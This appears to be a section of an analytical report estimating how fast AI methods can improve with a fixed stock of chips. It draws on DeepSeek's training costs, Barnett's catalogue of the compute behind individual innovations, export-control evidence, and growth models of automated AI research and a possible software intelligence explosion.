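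Part of the effect comes from how well the model fits the harness. In *PolyWorkBench* (2026), a test of long office-style tasks in several languages, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 92% in Anthropic's own harness and 70% in OpenAI's Codex. The score of GLM-5.1, a Chinese model, varied by less than one point across harnesses. *Finding the Right Fit* (2026) cites an experiment in which reinforcement learning improved a model by 0.6 points in its own developer's harness and by 22.6 points in Codex. Such a large gain may mainly show that the model was poorly adapted to the harness before training.

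The survey *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026) reports that GPT-4o solved 23% of the problems in a standard programming benchmark with one harness and 39% with another. Replacing Claude 3.5 Sonnet with the newer Claude Opus 4 in the same harness raised the score from 49% to 73%. More recent Claude and Gemini models scored only 2 to 4 points higher with their companies' own harnesses than with the best open-source ones. But *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) found a 9.5-point difference between harnesses for Claude Opus 4.5.

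The strongest counter-evidence comes from *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026), which tested three models in three harnesses on 642 programming tasks. The harness accounted for 0.3% of the variation in whether a run succeeded, compared with 2.7% for the model and 32% for the task. The harness had a much larger effect on token use. Kimi K3 used 1.3 million tokens per solved task in one harness and 2.6 million in another, so an owner could solve about twice as many tasks on the same chips by changing the harness. GLM-5.3, however, used about 3.6 million in all three.

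### Better answers or more answers

Longer thinking has to share the chips with everything else. Suppose a stock of chips serves one million answers a day at 1,000 tokens each, or a billion tokens in total. If the owner lets the model think until the average answer is 10,000 tokens long, the same chips serve about 100,000 answers. The 2.77× throughput gain that NVIDIA reported for DeepSeek-R1 on unchanged GB300s would raise that to

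$$\frac{10^9 \times 2.77}{10{,}000} = 277{,}000$$

The owner could also save long thinking for difficult questions. After the throughput gain, the chips could still serve a million answers a day if about 197,000 of them used 10,000 tokens each and the rest used 1,000. A system that identifies the difficult questions well could get much of the benefit of long thinking while still answering every question.

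These figures are somewhat optimistic, because the 2.77× comes from one model on one test, and tokens late in a long answer usually take more computation than early ones. A harness that halved the tokens needed for the same result would double the number of long answers again, to about 554,000.

Another difference is that training uses compute once, while thinking uses it for every answer. In the Claude comparison, extended thinking gave a compute-equivalent gain of about 3× but required 10 to 20 times as many tokens per answer. Training a model to get the same gain is usually the better choice with hundreds of millions of users, but an owner with a few hard problems would do better to let the existing model think.

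### Returns to extra spending

In July 2026, METR proposed the expenditure horizon as a measure of how much an AI agent achieves as its budget grows. It is the budget at which the agent and human experts would make the same progress on a problem. Agents tend to make faster progress than people on small budgets but run out of good ideas sooner, so they are the better use of money only below the horizon.

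METR tested this on the NanoGPT speedrun, starting from a record of 85.56 seconds set in March 2026. It used interviews and an AI model's estimates to put the human cost of each 1% improvement at about 16 hours of work, or $2,500. Each agent could spend up to $10,000 over five days, with access to 32 H100s. Claude Opus 4.8 sped up training by about 1.5%, which gave it a horizon of $3,300, and GPT-5.5 sped it up by about 1%, for a horizon of $2,300. Two older models, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, had horizons of zero because their apparent gains disappeared when METR repeated the measurements.

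The dollar values depend heavily on the assumed cost of human work. The horizon for Opus 4.8 would be $120 if a 1% improvement by people cost $1,000, and $14,400 if it cost $10,000. The contest's maintainer judged that only 50% to 60% of the two best agents' speed-up was good enough to accept.

For the newer models, progress rose roughly with the logarithm of spending, so each doubling of the budget produced a similar improvement. Experiments on GPUs accounted for 70% to 90% of the cost in most runs. METR attributes this partly to its own harness, which gave the agents constant access to 32 GPUs. The human contestants it interviewed mostly worked on a single GPU and said they were limited mainly by ideas. An owner with a fixed number of chips who relies on agents for research may therefore need more chip time per improvement than one who employs people, at least until agents get better at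 choosing experiments.

### Whether limits on data centres affect these gains

Some people argue that limits on data centres would not affect this channel, because harnesses and prompts are short programs and text files. That is largely right for developing a harness. Starace, an independent researcher, completed about 5,900 test runs through commercial AI services without owning a cluster. The country in the worked example could use its 10,000 H100s to run about 300 experiments the size of METR's at once. Davidson and colleagues point out that monitoring large training runs would not detect improvements that need so little computation.

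The argument is much weaker for reinforcement learning and long thinking. A limit on chips slows reinforcement learning, because each further step takes ten times as much computation as the last, and it restricts how many people can use long thinking. Such a limit would also slow the arrival of better base models, which tend to gain more from post-training.

However, even a strict limit does little to restrict the quality of a single answer. The best ARC-AGI-3 run cost less than $19,000, and an owner of 10,000 chips could spend far more on one important problem. A fixed stock of chips would make it hard to offer such answers to millions of people, but a government or criminal group could still get the few it wanted most.

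## Cases of progress with few chips or less training compute

An owner has to use the same chips for experiments on new methods and for the final training. If those experiments needed very large clusters, a fixed stock of chips would slow the search for better methods and hold back $G$. Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, estimated how much computation past experiments of this kind used.

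### The cost of 36 innovations

Barnett, a researcher at MIRI, started from DeepSeek-V3 and Meta's Llama 3, two open models whose developers describe their methods in detail. He listed 36 innovations that these models or their predecessors used in the main training run. For the paper behind each one, he added up the computation for every model the researchers trained, including ablations, and noted the combined peak rate of their chips. The table shows some of the results, with the hardware converted to H100s at 10¹⁵ FLOP/s each.

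| Innovation | Year | Experiments, FLOP | Hardware, in H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 2017 | 4 × 10¹⁹ | 0.1 |
| ZeRO, which divides a model's training data structures between chips | 2019 | negligible | 50 |
| PTD-P, a way to split one model across thousands of chips | 2021 | negligible | 480 |
| FlashAttention | 2022 | 6 × 10²⁰ | 2.5 |
| Chinchilla's division between model size and data | 2022 | 1.1 × 10²³ | not disclosed |
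| DeepSeek's compressed attention | 2024 | 1.6 × 10²³ | not disclosed |
| Multi-token prediction | 2024 | 3.9 × 10²³ | not disclosed |

About half of the 36 innovations would still have been possible if a regulator had capped each project at the computation OpenAI used to train GPT-2 in 2019, or at eight H100s. Nine needed negligible computation, mostly because they do the same mathematics more efficiently. Researchers know in advance that the answers will match, so they can time a few steps instead of training a whole model. Several of these methods still need a lot of hardware for a short time, as PTD-P did.

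The result for eight H100s is weaker than it looks because only 23 of the 36 entries have a hardware figure, and none of the eight entries from 2024 does. Seven of those eight used between 7 × 10²² and 4 × 10²³ FLOP. At 40% utilisation, eight H100s would need between eight months and almost four years for that much computation.

Experiments have also become more expensive. Excluding negligible experiments, the computation per innovation grew 2.5× a year (95% interval 1.9× to 3.4×) and the hardware grew 2.1×. Computing power per dollar rose only about 1.3× a year, so cheaper chips explain only part of the growth. If the trends continue to 2028, a typical innovation will take about 10²⁴ FLOP and 1,000 H100s.

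Those amounts are out of reach for most universities but small for the country in the worked example. Its 10,000 H100s perform about 3 × 10²³ FLOP a day at 35% utilisation, so they could finish a typical 2028 project in three or four days. All the experiments in Barnett's catalogue total about 1.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which would take them five days.

Finding these methods took more compute than Barnett counted, because he included only the experiments in the published papers. That leaves out failed ideas and much of the later work to check that a method still helps in a large model. If researchers try ten ideas that use similar amounts of compute for each one that works, the total is 50 days instead of five. Barnett also had no data on methods that OpenAI, Google or Anthropic keep secret. But researchers with few chips would probably run smaller trials and stop the unpromising ones sooner, so the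 work may have required less compute than it used.

Counting innovations also gives a small adjustment the same weight as the Transformer. In the reconstruction by Gundlach and colleagues, most of the gain since 2012 came from the Transformer and from Chinchilla's way of dividing compute between model size and training data. The Transformer's experiments would have fitted easily under a GPT-2 cap, but Chinchilla's, which took about 2,600 times as much computation, would not have. Researchers under the cap could still have invented the Transformer, but they might have underestimated it, because its advantage grows with scale.

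Barnett concludes that US export controls on chips are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress in rival countries. DeepSeek is the best-documented case for testing that view.

### DeepSeek-V3 and R1

DeepSeek trained both models on the H800, a version of the H100 with slower links between chips. Nvidia designed it for the Chinese market after the United States banned exports of the H100 in October 2022, and a year later the United States banned the H800 too. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) and *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) give these figures, with costs at an assumed rental price of $2 per GPU-hour:

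| Stage | H800s | GPU-hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| V3, main training | 2,048 | 2,664,000 | $5.33 million |
| V3, extension to longer texts | not stated | 119,000 | $0.24 million |
| V3, post-training | not stated | 5,000 | $0.01 million |
| R1-Zero, a first reasoning model | 512 | 101,000 | $0.20 million |
| R1, preparation of training data | not stated | 5,000 | $0.01 million |
| R1, training | 512 | 41,000 | $0.08 million |

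In DeepSeek's own tests, V3 performed about as well as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Its main training took less than two months and used a twelfth as many GPU-hours as Meta's training of Llama 3.1 405B.

Nearly all of that saving came from doing less arithmetic. V3 is a mixture-of-experts model that uses 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters for each token. With six operations per active parameter, training on 14.8 trillion tokens takes

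$$6 \times (3.7 \times 10^{10}) \times (1.48 \times 10^{13}) \approx 3.3 \times 10^{24}\ \text{FLOP}$$

which is also about a twelfth of Llama's 3.8 × 10²⁵. Each H800 therefore did roughly as much useful arithmetic per hour as one of Meta's H100s. In the accounting identity, the saving belongs mostly to $G$, because V3 reached a better result than Llama with far fewer operations.

Keeping the H800s that busy took a lot of engineering. The experts were on different servers, and at first the chips spent about as much time exchanging data as calculating. DeepSeek wrote a scheduling method, DualPipe, that processes two batches at once, so the chips can calculate on one while data for the other is in transit. DeepSeek also limited each token to experts on at most four servers, because links between servers carry less than a third as much data as links within them.

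A mixture-of-experts model wastes time if most tokens go to a few experts. The usual remedy is to penalise uneven use during training, but a strong penalty makes the model worse. DeepSeek instead gave each expert an adjustable bonus in the selection step. After every training step, the software lowers the bonus for overloaded experts and raises it for underused ones.

Training mostly in 8-bit arithmetic also needed a workaround. The H800 keeps only about 14 bits of precision when it adds up 8-bit products, and in one trial this caused errors of almost 2%. The engineers fixed this by moving the partial sums to more precise circuits after every 128 terms. Another change, compressed attention, mainly helps after training. It shrinks the data the model stores about earlier tokens, so each chip can serve more users.

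Training R1 from V3's base model with reinforcement learning took about 5% as many GPU-hours as training V3. On the AIME mathematics competition, R1 solved 80% of the problems, compared with 39% for V3 and 79% for OpenAI's o1. On difficult science questions, R1 scored 72%, V3 59% and o1 76%. R1 did slightly worse than V3 at following precise instructions. These are again DeepSeek's own measurements, except for o1's scores, which come from OpenAI.

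### What the headline costs left out

The V3 report says its $5.6 million cost figure excludes earlier research and trial runs. The published experiments for five DeepSeek innovations in Barnett's catalogue add up to about 5.4 × 10²³ FLOP, a sixth of the compute used for V3's main training. This is a minimum for part of the excluded work, since failed experiments would add to it.

R1's $294,000 training cost excludes the base model, which cost about $6 million, according to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*. DeepSeek also prepared for R1 with experiments on a 30-billion-parameter model, which it ran on A100s, an older Nvidia chip, but it doesn't report the GPU-hours. The $294,000 and $6 million figures are rental prices for the hours used, so they are a poor guide to the cost of owning a cluster.

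The declared GPU-hours are plausible. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) applies general formulas to V3 and predicts 2.5 million GPU-hours, close to the reported 2.8 million. But this estimate checks only the size of the final run. In June 2025, US officials told Reuters that DeepSeek had "large volumes" of H100s bought after the export ban, according to CTV News. Nvidia replied that DeepSeek had used lawfully acquired H800s. Even if Nvidia is right, 2,048 is the number of chips used in one training run, and an inspector would need to know how many chips DeepSeek has in total.

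### Chinese developers under export controls

The evidence on other Chinese companies comes mostly from tests of open-weight models, which anyone can download. Most of the strongest now come from Chinese developers such as DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai. In May 2026, Epoch AI found that the best open models since January had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months on its Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. The gap was eight points, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Epoch AI had earlier estimated a lag of three months, and *The Epoch Brief* (2026) describes the gap as slightly wider than in October 2025.

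*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) in July 2026, reports hacking tests of two Chinese models. On 70 short tasks, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 matched closed models from four months earlier, and DeepSeek V4-Pro matched one from five months earlier. The models also attempted a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, a task that would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as a model released almost seven months before it, while V4-Pro did worse than an older model that had never led the field. Earlier open models, released between January and September 2025, had trailed by six to ten months.

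The lag may not have kept shrinking. In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the newer GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind on a separate index of cyber skills. The two sets of tests differ, so the figures do not establish a trend. According to The Decoder, AISI and its US counterpart also tested Moonshot's Kimi K3, which beat GLM-5.2 but trailed the leading US models by a wide margin.

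Test conditions affect all these figures. Interconnects, a newsletter on open models, notes that general comparisons run every model in a simple standard setup rather than the harness its developer trained it in. AISI made no special effort to get the best performance from the open models and thinks it slightly underestimated them.

A lag that stays at four to seven months means the followers are improving about as fast as the leaders. One comparison in Epoch AI's data suggests that DeepSeek kept up much of that pace with almost no increase in training compute. Its R1 update of May 2025 used an estimated 4.0 × 10²⁴ FLOP and scored 142.2 on the Capabilities Index. Its V3.2 of December 2025 used an estimated 4.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP and scored 146.5. Over the same months, the top score among closed models rose from 147.3 (OpenAI's o3) to 153.5 (Google's Gemini 3 Pro). DeepSeek therefore gained about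 70% as much as the frontier, with 5% more training compute. This fits the earlier estimate of half to three-quarters of the frontier's pace, but the uncertainty in each score is about as large as DeepSeek's gain.

### Why export controls are not a clean test

Export controls restricted which chips Chinese companies could buy, but they never fixed the number of chips in China, and the rules kept changing. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) describes how the Trump administration broadly relaxed controls on Nvidia's H200, and how smugglers have reportedly moved chips through countries such as Malaysia and Singapore. Chinese companies can also buy Huawei's chips or rent Nvidia's in foreign data centres. Nobody has published a reliable count of the chips available to any of the developers above, so an observer cannot tell how much of their progress came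 from additional hardware.

They also had help from their rivals' models. DeepSeek says it did not deliberately include synthetic data in V3's main training. But Stanford CRFM's *DeepSeek Transparency Report* quotes DeepSeek's acknowledgement that some of the web pages it trained on contained many answers written by OpenAI's models. Other developers may have deliberately trained on rivals' outputs, which is called distillation, and The Decoder raises this as a possible reason for Kimi K3's weakness at hacking. If that is right, a follower can stay close to the leader on skills that appear in the leader's answers and still be far behind on others.

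Chatham House treats DeepSeek as evidence that chips are no longer a permanent chokepoint, but it accepts that export controls limit Chinese companies' computing resources. The measured lag cannot show how much the controls matter, because without them Chinese developers might have trailed by one month, or led. The record still rules out the strongest claim for the controls, that restricting the best chips would keep rivals years behind.

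### GPT-5 and GPT-4.5

GPT-5 is a different kind of case because OpenAI had plenty of chips. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) estimates that GPT-5's final training, including post-training, probably used less computation than that of GPT-4.5, the model before it. OpenAI had previously increased training computation about 100-fold with each full generation. The next such increase would have reached 10²⁷ FLOP, according to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, which is about 15 times Epoch AI's speculative estimate of 6.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP for GPT-5.

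In Epoch AI's explanation, post-training used to get about 1% as much computation as the main run. With the roughly tenfold gain from reasoning methods, a developer who had spent, for example, $200 million on the main run and $2 million on post-training could now get the same overall performance with a $20 million main run and the same $2 million of post-training.

OpenAI could in principle have applied the same post-training to GPT-4.5 and got an even better model, but Epoch AI thinks OpenAI lacked the time. Reinforcement learning on a larger model takes longer and needs more test runs, good post-training data is slow to produce, and Anthropic was ahead in coding. OpenAI therefore pushed post-training as far as it could on a smaller model. Epoch AI expected the dip in training compute to be temporary, because post-training would soon make up a large part of the total.

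GPT-5 was better than GPT-4.5 at many useful tasks, including coding, although its final training run used less computation. An outside tracker that measured every final training run at OpenAI and nothing else would probably have predicted a weaker model. A reporting threshold set between the two runs would have covered GPT-4.5 but not GPT-5. Some commentators also mistook the smaller run for a sign that scaling had stopped working.

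Because the tracker logs training runs, it would also have missed where OpenAI's computation went and how much it grew. A count of OpenAI's chips would have shown the growth. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's spending on computation for research and development, including both experiments and final runs, rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025. These figures rest on press reports and are uncertain. Epoch AI also found that most of OpenAI's computing power in 2024 went to experiments rather than to final training runs or serving users.

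### Applying the cases to a fixed stock

The cases do give an upper limit on the chips needed for particular results. If its chips were as productive as DeepSeek's, the country with 10,000 H100s could repeat all the GPU-hours that DeepSeek reported for V3 and R1 in about 12 days. A stock of that size frozen in 2023 would therefore have been more than enough to train a model close to the frontier of January 2025. That conclusion holds even if DeepSeek owned far more chips than it admits, provided that the country already knows the methods.

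That knowledge is the part a worldwide freeze would threaten. Of the 17 innovations that Barnett lists for V3, DeepSeek developed only five. The other 12 came from outside, many from companies such as Google, Meta and Microsoft that had large and growing clusters. The outside share may be higher, because developers tend to cite their own work. Under a freeze, developers everywhere would have to do such work with the chips they already had.

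Judging by GPT-5, an owner can free chips for experiments by shrinking the final training run and putting more into post-training. But OpenAI also had more computation for research in 2025 than in 2024, so this case cannot show whether the company's researchers would have found the same methods without new chips.

The choice of cases also probably overstates how much developers can achieve with few chips. DeepSeek became famous because its small training run succeeded, while a company that ran out of chips and gave up would be unlikely to publish a technical report about it. To estimate a rate of progress, researchers would need to choose developers in advance, hold each one's total number of chips, including rented ones, constant for two or three years, and test each new model. None of the developers in these cases worked under such conditions.

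## Mathematical models of progress on a fixed chip stock

Forecasts for a developer with a fixed stock of chips have to come from mathematical models. The simplest models assume a rate of improvement. In *Continued AI Scaling Requires Repeated Efficiency Doublings*, Lu (2026) calculates how much useful computation a constant physical budget delivers if efficiency keeps doubling at a fixed rate. By that formula, if efficiency tripled every year, three years would deliver about 24 times as much computation as one year at the starting efficiency, compared with 3 times if efficiency never improved. But a fixed stock might slow the improvement, because researchers need chips to find better methods.

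### Progress that depends on experiments

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, include that effect in a model with two equations. The first is

$$Y = F(A \times C)$$

$Y$ is the time horizon, METR's measure of the length of task an AI agent can complete half the time, where length is the time the task takes a skilled person. $C$ is the computation used for training. $A$ is a multiplier for the quality of the methods, like $G$ in the accounting identity, so $A \times C$ is effective compute. $F$ is the function that turns effective compute into a time horizon.

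The second equation gives the speed at which methods improve:

$$\frac{dA}{dt} = k\,A^{1-\beta}E^{\lambda}$$

Here $E$ is the computation spent on experiments (the accounting identity used the same letter for effective compute), and $k$ is a constant. The exponent $\lambda$ determines how much extra experiments help. If $\lambda = 0.5$, quadrupling $E$ doubles the speed of progress. The exponent $\beta$ determines how quickly ideas get harder to find. Dividing both sides of the equation by $A$ gives the growth rate, $kE^{\lambda}/A^{\beta}$. If $\beta = 1$ and $E$ is constant, the growth rate halves every time $A$ doubles.

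The growth rate of $A$ stays constant only if $E^{\lambda}$ grows as fast as $A^{\beta}$, so in the long run $A$ grows at $\lambda/\beta$ times the rate of $E$. If training and experiments keep the same shares of total computation, and $F$ is a power law, the growth rate of the time horizon is proportional to the growth rate of computation.

Whitfill and colleagues checked the power law on two families of open models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, whose developers used nearly the same methods for every model size. A single slope fitted both families fairly well. Models trained with ten times as much computation had time horizons about 2.8 times as long (an exponent of 0.454). The gains levelled off somewhat for the largest models. The team estimated many of the horizons from other benchmarks instead of measuring them.

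The team then applied the model to OpenAI's spending projections, under which the company's computation grows at close to the past rate until about 2028 and then more slowly. The model predicts that agents would reach a one-month time horizon at 50% reliability in 2033, instead of 2029 on the old trend. At 80% reliability, they would reach it seven years later than on the old trend. A one-week horizon at 50% reliability would be delayed by only two years, because agents would reach it before most of the slowdown. If the levelling-off in the Llama and Qwen data is real, that delay grows to seven years.

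The dates are already outdated because they assume that the time horizon doubles every seven months, and METR's more recent figures are as low as four months. The delays are more useful, but they describe a slowdown rather than a freeze.

### Experiments held constant

If computation stops growing, the proportional rule gives a long-run growth rate of zero, but progress need not stop on the day of the freeze. This follows from Whitfill and colleagues' second equation, though they do not work out this case.

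With $E$ fixed, $kE^{\lambda}$ is a constant. Let $g$ be the growth rate of $A$ at the start of the freeze. The equation becomes

$$\frac{dA}{dt} = g\,A(0)^{\beta}A^{1-\beta}$$

Multiplying both sides by $\beta A^{\beta-1}$ turns the left side into the rate of change of $A^{\beta}$ and leaves a constant on the right:

$$\frac{d(A^{\beta})}{dt} = \beta g\,A(0)^{\beta}$$

So $A^{\beta}$ rises in a straight line, and

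$$\frac{A(t)}{A(0)} = (1+\beta g t)^{1/\beta}$$

As $\beta$ approaches zero, this approaches ordinary exponential growth, $e^{gt}$. The table takes its starting rate, 3× a year, from the worked example, so $g = \ln 3 \approx 1.1$.

| Years after the freeze | Growth stays exponential | β = 0.5 | β = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3× | 2.4× | 2.1× |
| 3 | 27× | 7× | 4.3× |
| 5 | 243× | 14× | 6.5× |
| 10 | 59,000× | 42× | 12× |

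The three cases are hard to tell apart after one year but very different after five. Each doubling of $A$ takes $2^{\beta}$ times as long as the one before. With $\beta = 1$, the first doubling takes 11 months, the second 22 and the third 44.

Nobody has measured $\beta$ on its own, but Whitfill and colleagues cite an estimate of about 0.95 for $\lambda/\beta$ at OpenAI. Economists usually assume that $\lambda$ is at most 1, because researchers working in parallel duplicate some of each other's work. At that ratio, $\beta$ would be about 1.05 if $\lambda$ were 1 and about 0.53 if $\lambda$ were 0.5, so the last two columns cover a reasonable range. Exponential growth on fixed experiments would require experimental computation to have almost no effect.

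The effect on capability is smaller than the effect on $A$. If training computation is also fixed and the exponent is 0.454, three years of progress would make the time horizon 1.9 to 2.4 times as long in the last two columns, and 4.5 times as long in the exponential case. If the time horizon doubled every seven months, it would be 35 times as long after three years.

These results depend on whose experiments $E$ includes. For one country that can copy methods from abroad, the exponential column may be more accurate. Under a worldwide freeze, the last two columns apply. If the starting rate were also only 1.7× a year, as the GPT-2 comparisons suggest, the total gain over three years would be 2.6× to 3.2×.

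$E$ can also rise while the number of chips stays fixed, because an owner can replace chips with faster ones or move some from customers to researchers. Either change speeds up progress by a factor that depends on $\lambda$, but the growth rate then starts falling again.

### Adding people and AI researchers

In an extension of the model, Whitfill and colleagues replace experimental computation, $E$, with $E^{1-\alpha}L^{\alpha}$, where $L$ is the number of researchers. They take $\alpha$ to be about 0.67 and assume that OpenAI's staff keeps growing 1.6× a year. Halving the growth of computation then cuts the growth of the time horizon by about 45% instead of 50%. Because the formula is linear in the growth rates, stopping the growth of computation would cut it by about 90% in the long run. Methods would still improve about 1.35× a year as long as the staff kept growing 1.6× a year.

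Developers could add research labour much faster by running AI models than by hiring people. A developer with enough chips to train a frontier model could probably run hundreds of thousands of copies of it afterwards, according to *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, a 2025 report from the research organisation Forethought. Better methods would let the same chips run more copies, or more capable ones, which could find still better methods.

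Suppose AI models can do all the research and the number of copies is proportional to $A$. Replacing $E$ with $A$ in the second equation gives

$$\frac{dA}{dt} \propto A^{1-\beta} \times A^{\lambda} = A^{1+\lambda-\beta}$$

The growth rate is then proportional to $A^{\lambda-\beta}$. It rises over time if $\lambda$ is greater than $\beta$ and falls if $\lambda$ is smaller. Forethought writes the condition for a rising growth rate as $r > 1$, where $r$ is the number of times software doubles in quality for each doubling of cumulative research effort. In the notation used here, $r = \lambda/\beta$.

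A small example shows why 1 is the dividing line. One AI researcher writes one paper a month, and two papers are enough to double efficiency. After two months, the same chips can run two researchers. If the second doubling takes six papers and the third takes 18, two researchers finish the second in three months and four researchers finish the third in 4.5, so progress slows. If the second doubling takes only three papers and the third takes 4.5, those doublings take 1.5 and about 1.1 months, so progress accelerates. Forethought calls sustained acceleration of this kind on fixed hardware a software intelligence explosion.

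The evidence on $r$ comes mostly from other kinds of software. Epoch AI's estimates include 1.4 for image recognition, with a range from 0.8 to 2.4, and 0.8 for computer chess. Forethought raises these figures to a best guess of about 1 to 4 because they leave out post-training and new capabilities, each of which might double $r$. It then lowers the guess to 0.5 to 2 because researchers made the past gains while their supply of hardware was growing. Both adjustments are reasonable but rest on judgement, and the final range extends well to both sides of 1.

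Progress could be fast for a while even if $r < 1$ and there is no explosion. If the first doubling after full automation took one month and $r$ were 0.7, each doubling would take 35% longer than the last, but software would still improve about 30-fold in the first year on the same chips. The one-month starting point is an assumption.

### Partial automation

AI cannot yet do all the tasks in AI research, so *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) models two kinds of improvement separately. One increases the share of research tasks that AI can do, and the other increases research output per unit of computation on those tasks. Both kinds of improvement have to be fast enough for self-sustaining acceleration. If only efficiency improves, the tasks that still need people limit the pace of research. If AI only becomes able to do more tasks, the same chips have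 to cover more work.

Tadepalli estimates a return for each kind of improvement, again with a threshold of 1. The return is 3.45 for the share of tasks (95% interval 0.60 to 8.22) and 1.07 for efficiency (0.45 to 2.52). Progress accelerated in 49% of simulations that sampled over the uncertainty in each input. But the model uses chips only to run AI researchers and leaves out limits on experiments and training, so the 49% is probably too high for an owner who has to use one fixed stock for all three.

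### Whether experiments are the bottleneck

Whether a shortage of experiments can stop the feedback depends on how well extra thinking can replace them. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, $\sigma$. When $\sigma$ is above 1, a company with plenty of researchers can make good progress with few chips. When it is below 1, extra researchers eventually add almost nothing unless the company also gets more chips.

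In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) show that acceleration again requires $\lambda > \beta$ if $\sigma$ is above 1. With $\sigma$ below 1, the number of chips limits research effort, however many AI researchers the developer runs. Progress would speed up once as AI researchers were added, then slow along the curve for fixed experiments. It could keep accelerating only if $\beta$ were negative, meaning that ideas got easier to find. In that case, a constant human staff could have started an explosion without AI, which Whitfill and Wu find fairly implausible.

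They estimated $\sigma$ from 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Computation became much cheaper relative to researchers' pay over that period, and the companies bought far more of it per researcher. On a simple reading, $\sigma$ is 2.58, so computation and researchers are good substitutes.

The second estimate measures research computation by how many experiments it can run at close to the size of the largest AI models. Those experiments became more expensive because the models grew faster than computation became cheaper. This gives a $\sigma$ of −0.10, which is impossible in the mathematical model but statistically indistinguishable from zero. A value of zero would mean that extra researchers are useless without extra experiments.

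The data are too weak to choose between the two estimates. Whitfill and Wu relied on one press report that OpenAI spent a third as much on research computation as on training in 2024, and they applied that ratio to every company and year. Epoch AI later found that most of OpenAI's computing power in 2024 went to experiments, so the ratio was probably much higher. A constant error would have little effect, but a ratio that changed over time could distort both estimates. The second is especially vulnerable because assuming a constant ratio also makes the number of near-frontier experiments constant.

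Much of the disagreement is about how large an experiment has to be. Forethought points out that more efficient methods reduce the computation that any given experiment needs, and that OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of its computation. AI researchers could also catch design mistakes before a run and stop unpromising runs early. Whitfill and Wu note that better methods do not increase the number of full-size experiments, because they improve the experiments and the frontier model equally. Fixed hardware is a weak limit if small experiments are enough, but if researchers have to check each idea at nearly full size, they can check only a limited number of ideas a year on 10,000 chips.

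Training time is another possible limit. If each generation of models takes months to train, each round of feedback takes at least that long. Forethought suggests that developers could use part of each efficiency gain to shorten training. With a 30-fold gain, for instance, they could finish a run in a third of the time and still use ten times as much effective compute. Training time might therefore delay acceleration without preventing it.

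### An estimate of present feedback

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, estimate whether today's feedback is strong enough to sustain acceleration without growth in chips or staff. Whitfill and Wu are both co-authors, so this is not a fully independent check on their earlier work. The condition is that three quantities multiply to more than 1:

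$$\text{return to research} \times \text{AI's effect on research} \times \text{methods' effect on capability} > 1$$

The first is the growth rate of $A$ divided by the growth rate of research effort. The team assumes both have grown about 3× a year, which gives a return of 1. For the third, it uses 6.5, the slope of Epoch AI's Capabilities Index against the logarithm of training computation, so a tenfold increase in effective compute adds about 15 points. The condition therefore holds if each extra point on the index raises research effort by at least 1/6.5, or about 15%.

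To estimate the actual effect, the team compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025, with Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points higher. Anthropic's staff had reported that Claude made them about four times as productive. If all of that gain came over those 16 points, each point added

$$4^{1/16} - 1 \approx 9\%$$

That is below the 15% threshold, so the team concludes that the present feedback is too weak to sustain acceleration by itself. A gain of 15% per point would have made staff more than nine times as productive.

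The 9% figure is a rough estimate that combines a productivity survey about one model, Claude Mythos Preview, with the index score of another. People also tend to overestimate how much AI helps them, and faster staff don't speed up the experiments they have to wait for, which suggests that the true figure is lower. But 9% is an average over more than a year, and the effect of each new index point is probably rising. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computation used for internal coding by AI had grown 100-fold in six months.

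The threshold is also uncertain because it depends on how fast methods improve. The table shows the same calculation with other published rates of improvement and all other inputs unchanged.

| Growth of $A$ per year | Source of the rate | Gain needed per index point |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5× | Gundlach and colleagues, small models | 42% |
| 2.5× | Gundlach and colleagues, frontier scale | 18% |
| 3× | Used by Cunningham and colleagues | 15% |
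| 10× | Epoch AI essay, all improvements in methods and data | 7% |

At 10× a year, the 9% estimate would be above the threshold, so the conclusion depends on a number on which researchers' estimates differ widely. Using a different method, Tadepalli similarly estimates that knowing the rate of efficiency progress would remove 45% of the uncertainty about whether acceleration occurs, while knowing all the other inputs would remove 24%.

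Acceleration could also start and then stop. Cunningham and colleagues consider a case where AI improves only one of two necessary parts of training. If each part uses half the computation and AI nearly eliminates the computation needed for one, the total falls by about half and then hardly falls further. Software that already uses a chip at 50% of its maximum speed can at most double in efficiency. Such temporary acceleration is most likely in kernels and other code that a program can check automatically. METR's speedrun experiment, in which agents soon ran out of good ideas, fits this pattern.

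### Scale-dependent methods

All of these models treat $A$ as a multiplier that works equally well at any scale. The small-model experiments suggest otherwise, because the Transformer's advantage over older designs grew with computation. In August 2026, Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* set out what this could mean for a fixed stock, using figures from the paper by Gundlach and colleagues:

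| 2017 to 2025 | Training computation grows as it did | Training computation stays at 10¹⁸ FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Total gain from methods | 21,400× | 155× |
| Doubling time | about 7 months | about 13 months |
| Equivalent rate | 3.5× a year | 1.9× a year |

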